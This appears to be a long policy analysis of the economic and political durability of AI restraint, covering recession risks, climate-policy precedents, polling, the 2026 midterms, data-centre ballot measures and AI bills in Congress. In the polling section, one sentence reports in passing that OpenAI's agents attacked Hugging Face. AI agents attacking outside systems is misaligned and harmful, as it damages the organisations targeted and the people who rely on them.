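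Pension funds spread the loss more widely. Suppose a fund has half its money in US shares, a third of that is in companies that depend on AI, and the shares of those companies fall by 30%. The fund loses 5%. Workers with individual retirement accounts would see the loss in their next statement. A traditional pension scheme would still owe its members the same pensions, so employers or taxpayers would have to make up the difference.

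A fall in share prices can also hurt people who own no shares, because richer households feel less wealthy and spend less. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that a 7% fall in the S&P 500 over the second half of 2026 would leave household wealth flat for the year and reduce GDP growth by about two-thirds of a percentage point. Knightley assumes that wealth affects spending much less, so this estimate is probably towards the high end.

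A rough calculation suggests that a sudden halt could bring the economy close to recession. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate that the largest technology companies' capital spending in 2026 would equal about 2% of GDP. If a government stopped half of that spending, and half of the equipment would have been imported, GDP would fall by 0.5%. The economy would also lose the 0.73 points that AI investment added to growth in early 2026, and the fall in share prices would subtract another two-thirds of a point. Growth would drop from 2.1% to about 0.2%, before counting any offset from interest rate cuts or from builders finding other projects. Leicht expects a ban on data centre construction to crash the AI market, and a crash could do more damage than this.

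But most of this damage happens once. If a government survived the first two years, the losses on shares and cancelled projects would already have happened, and its successor could not undo them by repealing the restraint. The successor could still start a new boom by lifting the cap, though. That would stimulate the economy without spending public money, which would be especially attractive in a recession.

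### What recessions have done to environmental promises

The United States has had twelve recessions since 1946. At that rate, the chance of at least one recession during an eleven-year agreement is about five in six. At the slower rate since 1983, it is about two in three.

No country has kept an AI cap through a recession, so the nearest evidence comes from environmental policy. *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle* (Kahn and Kotchen, 2010) found that when unemployment rose in an American state, residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". National surveys also linked higher state unemployment to less belief that global warming was happening and less support for policies against it. *Declining Public Concern about Climate Change* (Scruggs and Benegal, 2012) examined decades of American polls along with European data and concluded that the 2008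 recession was the most likely reason for the drop in concern. It predicted that concern would recover with the job market.

Comparing states or years can mislead because other things changed at the same time. After 2008, the Tea Party movement emerged and Republicans became much more hostile to climate policy. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz (2017), in *Public Opinion on Climate Change*, used interviews with the same Americans before and after the financial crisis and found little sign that people whose own finances or local economies had worsened became less convinced about climate change. Signals from politicians seemed to matter more. Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found that the pandemic had not reduced their concern about the climate.

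The later studies follow individuals, so they are better evidence about the effect of losing a job or income. They are less able to rule out an effect on the whole country at once, such as newspapers and politicians no longer talking about the climate because they are focused on the economy. A recession might weaken support for AI restraint in the same way.

Governments' behaviour was also mixed. In December 2008, three months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, European leaders agreed on climate targets for 2020, though they gave heavy industry more free emission permits. Spain, short of money, cut the payments it had promised to solar plants that were already running. In 2011 President Obama stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from tightening the limit on ozone pollution, citing the need to reduce regulatory burdens while the economy recovered.

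The most direct test was a California ballot measure in November 2010, funded largely by oil companies, that would have suspended the state's climate law until unemployment stayed at or below 5.5% for a year. Unemployment was above 12% at the time, but voters rejected the measure by about 62% to 38%. The result is encouraging for restraint, but California is unusually green, and the measure's opponents outspent its supporters.

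In March 2020 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would generally not penalise companies that missed pollution monitoring and reporting because of the pandemic. It ended this policy after five months. That May, President Trump told agencies to look for rules they could waive to help the recovery, continuing the deregulation he had begun before the pandemic. The European Union, by contrast, raised its target for cutting emissions by 2030 from 40% to 55% that December.

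In these cases, governments more often postponed new burdens or relaxed enforcement than repealed their main laws. If AI policy followed the same pattern, a recession would threaten a scheduled tightening more than a cap already in force. Plan A's near-total pause around 2035 is such a tightening, and a recession in 2034 would give governments a strong excuse to postpone it.

### When the slump comes from AI

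An ordinary recession, caused by an oil shock or a banking crisis, would make forgone growth more tempting. Tax revenue would be falling, and companies could promise that jobs and investment would follow as soon as the government raised the cap.

If a slump began with a collapse in AI shares, restraint would cost less, because investors would already have taken their losses and companies would already have cancelled data centres. The recession of 2008 had a similar effect on Europe's emissions trading system. Factories produced less and needed fewer permits, so the cap stayed in place but became much easier to meet. The price of a permit fell from almost €30 in mid-2008 to about €8 by February 2009.

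A bust might also give governments some leverage over AI companies. In May 2009, while the US government was rescuing General Motors and Chrysler, carmakers accepted tougher fuel economy standards, though they also agreed because they wanted one national standard instead of separate state rules. An AI company that needed a rescue might accept a training cap as a condition, but the cap would be most at risk in the next boom, when the company no longer needed help.

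A slump in which people blamed AI for losing their jobs could make restraint popular. According to Knightley, by August 2026 AI had been the most cited reason for announced US layoffs for five months in a row, accounting for 112,713 job cuts, or 24% of the total. Companies may be naming AI partly to impress investors, and Soto and colleagues found no broad displacement of workers so far. But in the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progress was rapid, with about half of the decline due to AI. If many voters were worse off even as the economy grew, they would have little reason to regret giving up that growth.

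### Paying the losers

Compensating displaced workers would cost little. Paying 200,000 builders and engineers $50,000 each would cost $10 billion, about 0.03% of GDP. Support can also pay for itself. Karger and colleagues cite a study of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. The programme shortened unemployment by about four months on average, raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000 and recovered its cost.

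Compensating shareholders for a $5 trillion fall in share prices would cost about 16% of a year's GDP, and most of the money would go to the rich. Nobody could compensate the people who would have received income from AI that was never built, because nobody would know who they were.

A broader payment to all citizens might win more support. In the survey, 37% of economists favoured a universal basic income and 72% favoured retraining for workers affected by AI, while the general public supported both. Funding the payment would be harder. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 120% in 2036, and restraint would push that ratio higher by reducing GDP. But the CBO assumes that AI adds only 0.1 points to annual growth, and losing all of that for ten years would raise the ratio to only about 121%, leaving aside lost tax revenue. Politicians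 who expect AI to raise growth enough to bring the debt under control will see restraint as far more costly.

Governments could avoid much of the need for compensation by restricting AI less. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes the most careful proposals as a coordinated slowdown of only the most capable systems, triggered by agreed risk thresholds. Firms and households would keep the AI they had, and data centres could keep earning money by running it. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of advanced chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6–10.1 million a year, so a fully used rack pays for itself in about a year.

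The design of the restraint would affect these rents. A ban on new data centres would make existing ones scarcer and more profitable, so their owners might come to defend the ban. A cap on training would free the chips that companies now use for their largest runs, which would lower rents and give owners a reason to oppose the cap.

Keeping access to existing AI would please businesses but could disappoint people who backed restraint because they feared for their jobs. A frontier cap would not stop employers from replacing staff with systems already on sale. Layoffs could continue for years as firms learned to use those systems better, and these supporters might decide that the cap had failed.

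## What surveys and experiments show about public support

About two-thirds of Americans think AI is developing too fast, and a similar share support a pause when pollsters propose one. But many prefer safety standards to a ban when pollsters offer both, and nobody has yet had to give anything up for a pause.

### Support depends on the alternative

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The pollsters recruited participants by random sampling, which is more reliable than letting people volunteer.

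Questions about a pause get similar results. In a summer 2025 poll of 1,509 adults, 67% favoured and 16% opposed a temporary pause, until stronger regulations exist, on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, according to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. The pollsters told respondents that some experts had proposed the idea but didn't mention any objection to it.

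A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restraint, found that 64% of respondents wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% agreed with both, even though companies cannot pause development and continue it slowly at the same time.

The most useful poll, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between options, including a ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. The institute favours regulation and used volunteers from online panels, so its percentages deserve some caution, but the differences in results between its questions are informative.

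| Choice offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. Yet only 21% chose a temporary ban, a similar policy, over standards. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, so the question that made them choose is probably the better measure of support.

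A government could therefore replace a pause with mandatory standards and satisfy most of the pause's supporters. Weak standards would reverse the policy without many voters noticing, while standards that required proof of control no company could supply would have the same effect as a pause and be more popular.

### Little change since 2023

In 2023, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down, according to a collection of polls by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026). Polls in 2026 have found between 63% and 71% support on similar questions. Support has lasted without a recent disaster, which is mildly encouraging for durability.

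The events of summer 2026 did not obviously increase public support for restraint either. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found that 63% held that view in February. The 64% in September came after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and the heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Excluding them, its figure would be 75%. The two polls therefore don't show a rise, though differences in their methods might be masking one.

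Attitudes toward AI itself are less stable. Gallup found that they improved for two years and then became less positive in 2026, especially among young adults.

Young adults' views matter because they will make up more of the electorate by 2040. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, they were the least worried group: 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those over 65. But an October 2026 poll found that 65% of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The September poll also found more worry among the young. The September and October results are more believable because both polls used random samples, and volunteer panels are known to be particularly unreliable for young adults. If young adults remain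 more worried, support for AI restraint would slowly grow as they replace older voters.

### Britain, the EU and China

Finke observes that data on public support for limits are sparse in most countries. Britain is an exception. Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME on a YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Of those polled, 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before releasing them.

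A European Union survey published in February 2025 found that 84% of people thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and transparency, but more than 60% viewed its use there positively. These results are little evidence of whether Europeans would support a pause.

In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population as a whole. Public opinion has less direct influence on policy in China, but under a policy of restraint the government would still have to give up a technology its citizens apparently like.

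### Support is not importance

People can sincerely favour a pause without ever basing their vote on it. In May 2026, 40% of American voters told Fox News pollsters that federal action on AI regulation was extremely urgent, and another 37% called it very urgent, but respondents can call any number of issues urgent. To measure how much AI regulation matters to their vote, a pollster would have to make them choose between candidates who also differ on taxes, abortion and immigration.

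Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to support. In Labow's figures, 23% trust Democrats more on AI, 21% trust Republicans more, and 39% trust neither.

Committed Democrats are more demanding. In a Hart Research survey of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states, conducted in late October and early November 2026, 88% wanted candidates to promise a comprehensive AI law in their first year, according to Segye Ilbo's *미 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"*. A group that supports AI regulation hosted the event where party strategists discussed the results. The finding bears on whether a president elected in 2028 would adopt restraint, but a first-year promise puts no pressure on anyone to maintain it in the eighth year. Votes cast in the November 2026 elections are a stricter test of public support.

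### What people would give up

Some pollsters have asked whether people support restraint despite its drawbacks, the mildest of which is slower progress. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025), a press release from an advocacy group, reports that 57% of 1,700 registered voters in September 2025 wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if AI advanced more slowly. When asked whether companies should prove their systems safe before release, with no mention of slower progress, 79% agreed. Mentioning slower progress might account for some of that 22-point difference, but the two questions also propose different policies. Gallup found that 80% favoured prioritising safety even if development slowed. For people who think AI is moving too fast, slower progress is the purpose of restraint, so accepting it shows little willingness to sacrifice.

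Losing ground to China is a more serious drawback of restraint. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters also found majority support for stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. Swartz gives no percentages for this trade-off, so readers cannot tell how much mentioning China reduced support.

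Americans care about leading in AI, but less than politicians do. In June 2026, 43% told the Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Those who named a current leader picked China by three to one, so many people may not see losing the lead as a new sacrifice.

According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it, and most also want the United States to develop it faster than China. A joint slowdown could satisfy people who want both, as long as China complied. If China seemed to be cheating, they would have to choose, and survey answers they gave before that suspicion arose would be a poor guide to their choice.

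None of these questions specified a sum of money, so the nearest evidence on willingness to pay comes from climate policy. In a 2018 survey by AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, 57% of Americans said they would pay an extra $1 a month on their electricity bill to combat climate change, but only 23% would pay $40. Bechtel and Scheve (2013) asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. Support was lower for agreements that cost households more and higher for those that included more countries.

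The forgone gains from AI restraint could easily exceed $40 a month. By the fifth year of the earlier calculation, they came to about $42 a month per person if restraint lowered annual growth by 0.1 percentage points, and about $210 if it lowered growth by half a point. The climate evidence suggests that most voters would refuse to pay that much as a fee. But voters would not be billed for forgone growth, so restraint might keep more support than an equally expensive tax. Opponents' best strategy would be to put a number on the loss and repeat it.

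### The votes a leader loses by breaking a promise

Political scientists call the domestic penalty for going back on a public commitment an audience cost. It is the part of reversal cost most open to experiment. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, told a national sample of American adults about a country that invades its neighbour. The president either stays out or threatens to use force and then does nothing. The invasion succeeds in both versions, but 49% disapproved of the president who made the empty threat, compared with 33% for the one who stayed out.

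The audience cost is the difference, 16 percentage points. If one in ten of those additional critics switched to the other party, the president's margin would shrink by 3.2 points, more than the popular vote gap in 2024. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, because Tomz measured only approval of the president's handling of a single crisis.

Presidents can escape much of this penalty by citing new information, as Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*. A president ending an AI pause would have plenty to cite, such as a secret report on a Chinese data centre that voters could not check. A government that left a treaty under a supreme-interests clause would already have such an explanation.

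In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2014) tested how people react to breaking trade agreements. Learning that a policy would break an agreement mainly influenced people without firm views on trade. If the same is true of AI, people who dislike the pause would not punish a president for ending it, and those who support it would object even without a treaty. The treaty commitment would mainly influence people without firm views, who may also be the least likely to base their vote on AI.

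Snyder and Borghard (2011) doubt that the penalty matters much outside experiments. They argue that leaders keep their threats vague and that the public cares more about the policy than about the leader's consistency. Experimenters also tell every participant about the broken promise, whereas many voters would never hear that a technical committee had quietly raised a training cap.

### Promises made by somebody else

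The president in Tomz's experiment breaks his own promise, but a successor would be most likely to end an AI pause. In *The Decider's Dilemma*, Croco (2011) studied leaders in office when wars ended. Those responsible for their country's involvement risked punishment if they failed to win, while successors with no connection to that decision had more freedom to settle. A new president who had opposed the AI pause from the start would be in a similar position to those successors, and might lose more votes by keeping the pause than by ending it.

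Experiments on alliances are more encouraging. Tomz and Weeks (2021), in *Military Alliances and Public Support for War*, found that Americans were far more willing to defend a country if the United States had a treaty with it. Respondents worried about the United States' reputation and felt a moral obligation. The treaty made the biggest difference when intervention would be costly. Voters can evidently care about a promise their country made, whoever was president at the time. But an AI deal would be with China, and voters are unlikely to feel much loyalty to a rival.

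Treaty exits divide the public by party. In an American survey experiment, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that Democrats tended to oppose leaving international organisations and Republicans tended to support it. Tingley and Tomz (2022) found that criticism from other countries increased Americans' support for complying with the Paris Agreement, and that the effect was larger among Democrats. When President Trump announced the first withdrawal from Paris in 2017, a Washington Post–ABC News poll found 59% against and 28% in favour. Most Republicans supported him, so he could leave despite majority opposition without offending his own voters.

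### Whether AI becomes a party issue

AI has divided Americans far less than climate change has. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was not a polarised issue. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation.

The partisan gap is wider on other questions. In Labow's figures, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. The October poll reported by The Pulse of NH found that 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing work or hours to AI. These are different questions asked in different months, so the results can't show whether the gap is growing.

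Politicians have not yet given voters clear party cues, the signals people use to work out what their side should think. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that likely Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the question of a pause, while Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on new data centres. Leicht notes that moderate Democrats attacked the data centre bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez as "idiocy" and "China First" within hours. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, but about half of Republicans still think AI is moving too fast.

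Climate opinion looked much like this in the 1990s. *A Widening Gap* (Dunlap and McCright, 2008) cites Gallup polls in which roughly half of both Democrats and Republicans thought in 1997 that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans.

If the same happened with AI, and the share of Republicans who think it is moving too fast fell from 54% to 30%, the national figure would drop from 64% to about 53%, assuming that Republicans and people who lean Republican make up 45% of adults. That would still be a majority, but a Republican president could end the pause without losing many supporters. The White House changes party so often that, if only one party supported a pause, a president from the other party would probably take office before 2040.

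Advocates might cause a partisan split over AI restraint. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2021) found that Republicans became more sceptical about climate change after news coverage increasingly featured Democratic politicians who supported action on it. Messages from Republican sceptics were less common in the news and seemed to matter less. A Democratic president who made an AI pause a signature achievement could provoke the same reaction, so the pause might last longer if prominent Republicans shared the credit from the start.

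## Elections, lobbying and AI in 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, in the first national election in which AI was a prominent issue. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*, and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. Three House races were still open on 2 December (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

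Voters mainly cited high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, according to Scripps News' *Washington faces new reality after Democratic wave victory*. How much AI mattered to them is disputed, and the answer could affect whether politicians keep burdensome promises about AI.

### What voters told pollsters

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the combined 56% as a response about "AI and data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* also reports that over half of voters called the issue a major factor, but it refers to "AI data centers". A voter who cared only about electricity bills could have given the same answer. The two networks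 may have used the same interviews, since CBS News explained in 2025 that the research firm SSRS polled voters that year for six news organisations, including both networks.

Few voters named AI as their single most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll in which 3% chose AI data centres. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, as saying that AI came last, at 1%, among the things that drove people's votes. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, AI companies ranked alongside health insurers and drug makers. A president might therefore lose very few votes by quietly weakening an AI cap, even if many voters disapproved.

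Reason objects that nobody would have named data centres in 2024, and that anger about them feeds wider anger about prices. It also reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't, perhaps because Republicans had also turned against data centres. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to campaign on the issue.

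Other evidence suggests the issue helped Democrats. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But some people may have turned against data centres because President Trump promotes them. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans had records favourable to AI. This count is hard to interpret without the same figure for Republicans who won.

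### Forty-one local votes

Data centres did much worse when voters could reject them directly. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local measures, 40 of which went against the industry. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that favoured them, though some accounts wrongly say that they passed more than 40 restrictions. The 27 included five full bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums and two measures that were only statements of opinion.

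Some of these limits will be hard to reverse. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*. In Piqua, Ohio, voters removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta data centre, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Their removal gives other local politicians a good reason not to approve data centres.

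Companies that already own data centres may also come to defend the bans. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* predicts that these owners will face less new competition and perhaps charge higher rents.

But these measures do little to restrain frontier AI. In Ohio, projects that already have permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Companies can also build elsewhere.

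State politicians changed their positions quickly. In 2025 Governor Greg Abbott said Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, under electoral pressure, he announced that the state would stop issuing data centre permits, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that it was still issuing some before the election. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium on construction.

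### Can one coalition support both?

Most opponents of data centres give reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of utilities, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. A leader of the campaign against a site in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, told reporters that she did not oppose AI in general.

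People who complain about water or noise may be expressing a wider unease about AI. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good are the ones who oppose data centres nearby. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in a Newsweek discussion that anxiety about AI shapes how people see data centres. If he is right, cheaper electricity would not end the opposition.

On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from the energy costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If household energy costs stopped rising and opposition to data centres fell, advocates of frontier restraint would lose many of their apparent allies.

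Fear for jobs is a third concern. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, heard it from young union members in Michigan, but said his side did not yet have a strong set of policies to offer them. A training cap would do little for these workers, because it leaves existing AI in use.

William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after building his campaign on opposition to local data centres and calling for a pause on AI development. His win is weak evidence of support for a pause, because Democrats gained 45 House seats that day, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026), and most of those candidates had not proposed a pause. Also in Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, who wants to ban superintelligence, won a Senate seat against Mike Rogers, who had himself supported a moratorium on data centres. El-Sayed's term runs until January 2033, so he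 could defend a deal made in 2029 through its first four years.

Combining AI safety with opposition to data centres could also make AI restraint a partisan issue. Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) and found the parties close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security. But on data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Republican voters are less enthusiastic than their representatives, and 52% oppose a data centre in their community. Still, a senator who would support safety tests might reject them in a bill that also stopped data centre construction.

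### What the money bought

Two networks of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates) did most of the AI industry's campaigning. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives both networks' totals, and Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives the totals for a smaller group critical of the industry.

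| Group | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates elected, with two races then uncalled |
| Public First | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of its 17 candidates elected |
| Guardrails Alliance | More than $1 million against each of two candidates | Both lost |

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is weak evidence that its spending changed results, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. If 38 of the 48 had a 95% chance of winning without the network's money and the other ten had an even chance, about 41, or 85%, would have been expected to win anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an investigation by The Intercept, says only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general election races.

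The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. In South Carolina, groups tied to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the report, on Senator Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state Trump had carried by 18 points.

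A super PAC can also influence lawmakers it never campaigns against. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tech regulation, argues that Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety. If a lawmaker decided not to sponsor a bill after seeing what happened to Bores, election results would not show it. But Bores said the spending had drawn attention to the issue, so it may have encouraged other lawmakers.

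The side that wanted more regulation outspent the industry, contrary to what Olson's reasoning implies, because an AI company, Anthropic, provided part of its money. Anthropic might not fund the defense of a pause, since its chief executive has called one undesirable. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

Technology investors also spent far more through other channels. Elon Musk put more than $445 million into the election. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. These donors have many interests besides AI, so nobody can say how much of the money was for AI policy.

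Registered federal lobbying costs much less. In 2024 OpenAI disclosed about $1.8 million and Anthropic about $0.7 million, while Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, disclosed about $24 million. These totals are a poor guide to access. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites a report that Mark Zuckerberg started the discussions behind the White House accord of September 2026 and circulated language that went into it.

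### What the new Congress can do

From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena AI companies and officials, and the Senate majority can reject the president's nominees. Congress can also fund the government's model testers or refuse to fund programmes that promote AI, although Trump has to sign spending bills. None of these powers automatically changes executive policy. Investigations can also end when the majority that ordered them loses control, which could happen as soon as January 2029.

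Passing a law is harder. If Senate Democrats stay united, they need four Republican votes to get past a filibuster. Trump could then veto the bill. He told an interviewer after the election, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone votes, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

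Crowell & Moring list the main proposals on frontier AI as they stood on 18 November.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Require audits and incident reports; let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in June; 11 co-sponsors from both parties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Bar the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September |
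| Human Control Over AI Act | Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards are in place | Planned |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Require developers to be able to shut systems down; let the homeland security secretary order it after certain catastrophes | Planned |
| SAFE AI Act | Mark Warner (Democrat) | Set up federal testing and verification of models | Proposed in July |

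Bills that do not become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January lapse, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

The Sanders–Casar bill and Khanna's proposal come closest to AI restraint as defined here, but the pauses they propose could be short. The Sanders–Casar pause on development would last only until the new agency existed, and a president could then appoint people who wanted development to resume. The FRONTIER Act has more bipartisan support, but a commerce secretary would have to choose to use its power to stop development.

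### Will voters still care?

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how public concern usually fades. In his "issue-attention cycle", experts worry about a problem before the public notices. A dramatic event then causes public alarm and enthusiasm for solving it. People gradually realise what a solution would require, lose interest and turn to something else. Agencies and programmes created during the enthusiasm often continue after it fades.

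American concern about AI in 2026 looks like the second stage of Downs's cycle, because voters have not yet had to make sacrifices for restraint. Plan A would need that concern to grow until the 2028 election and then last once voters have to make those sacrifices. Downs expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than most, because people could see pollution and it threatened nearly everyone. Voters can also see data centres and electricity bills, so complaints about those may last, but the danger from frontier AI is less visible.

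Concern about pollution produced durable law. In October 1972 a Democratic Congress overrode President Nixon's veto of the Clean Water Act by 52 votes to 12 in the Senate and 247 to 23 in the House. The law is still in force, though public attention soon moved to the energy crisis. Many Republicans voted to override, and today's Democrats would also need Republican votes to override a veto.

The campaign for a nuclear freeze is a less encouraging precedent. In 1982, voters in nine of the ten states that held referendums on halting the American and Soviet nuclear build-up supported a halt. The House passed a non-binding resolution in 1983. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states in 1984, and the movement faded without achieving a freeze. Those voters had at least endorsed restraint on the weapons themselves, whereas the local measures of 2026 concerned data centers rather than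 AI itself.

Restrictions on buildings can last for decades, however. In 1976 California prohibited new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. It never did, and the ban was still in force more than forty years later. A ban on AI development until researchers proved it safe might also last because its condition was never met. But utilities were already losing interest in nuclear plants because of their cost, so they had less reason to fight California's ban than AI companies would have to fight a cap on training.
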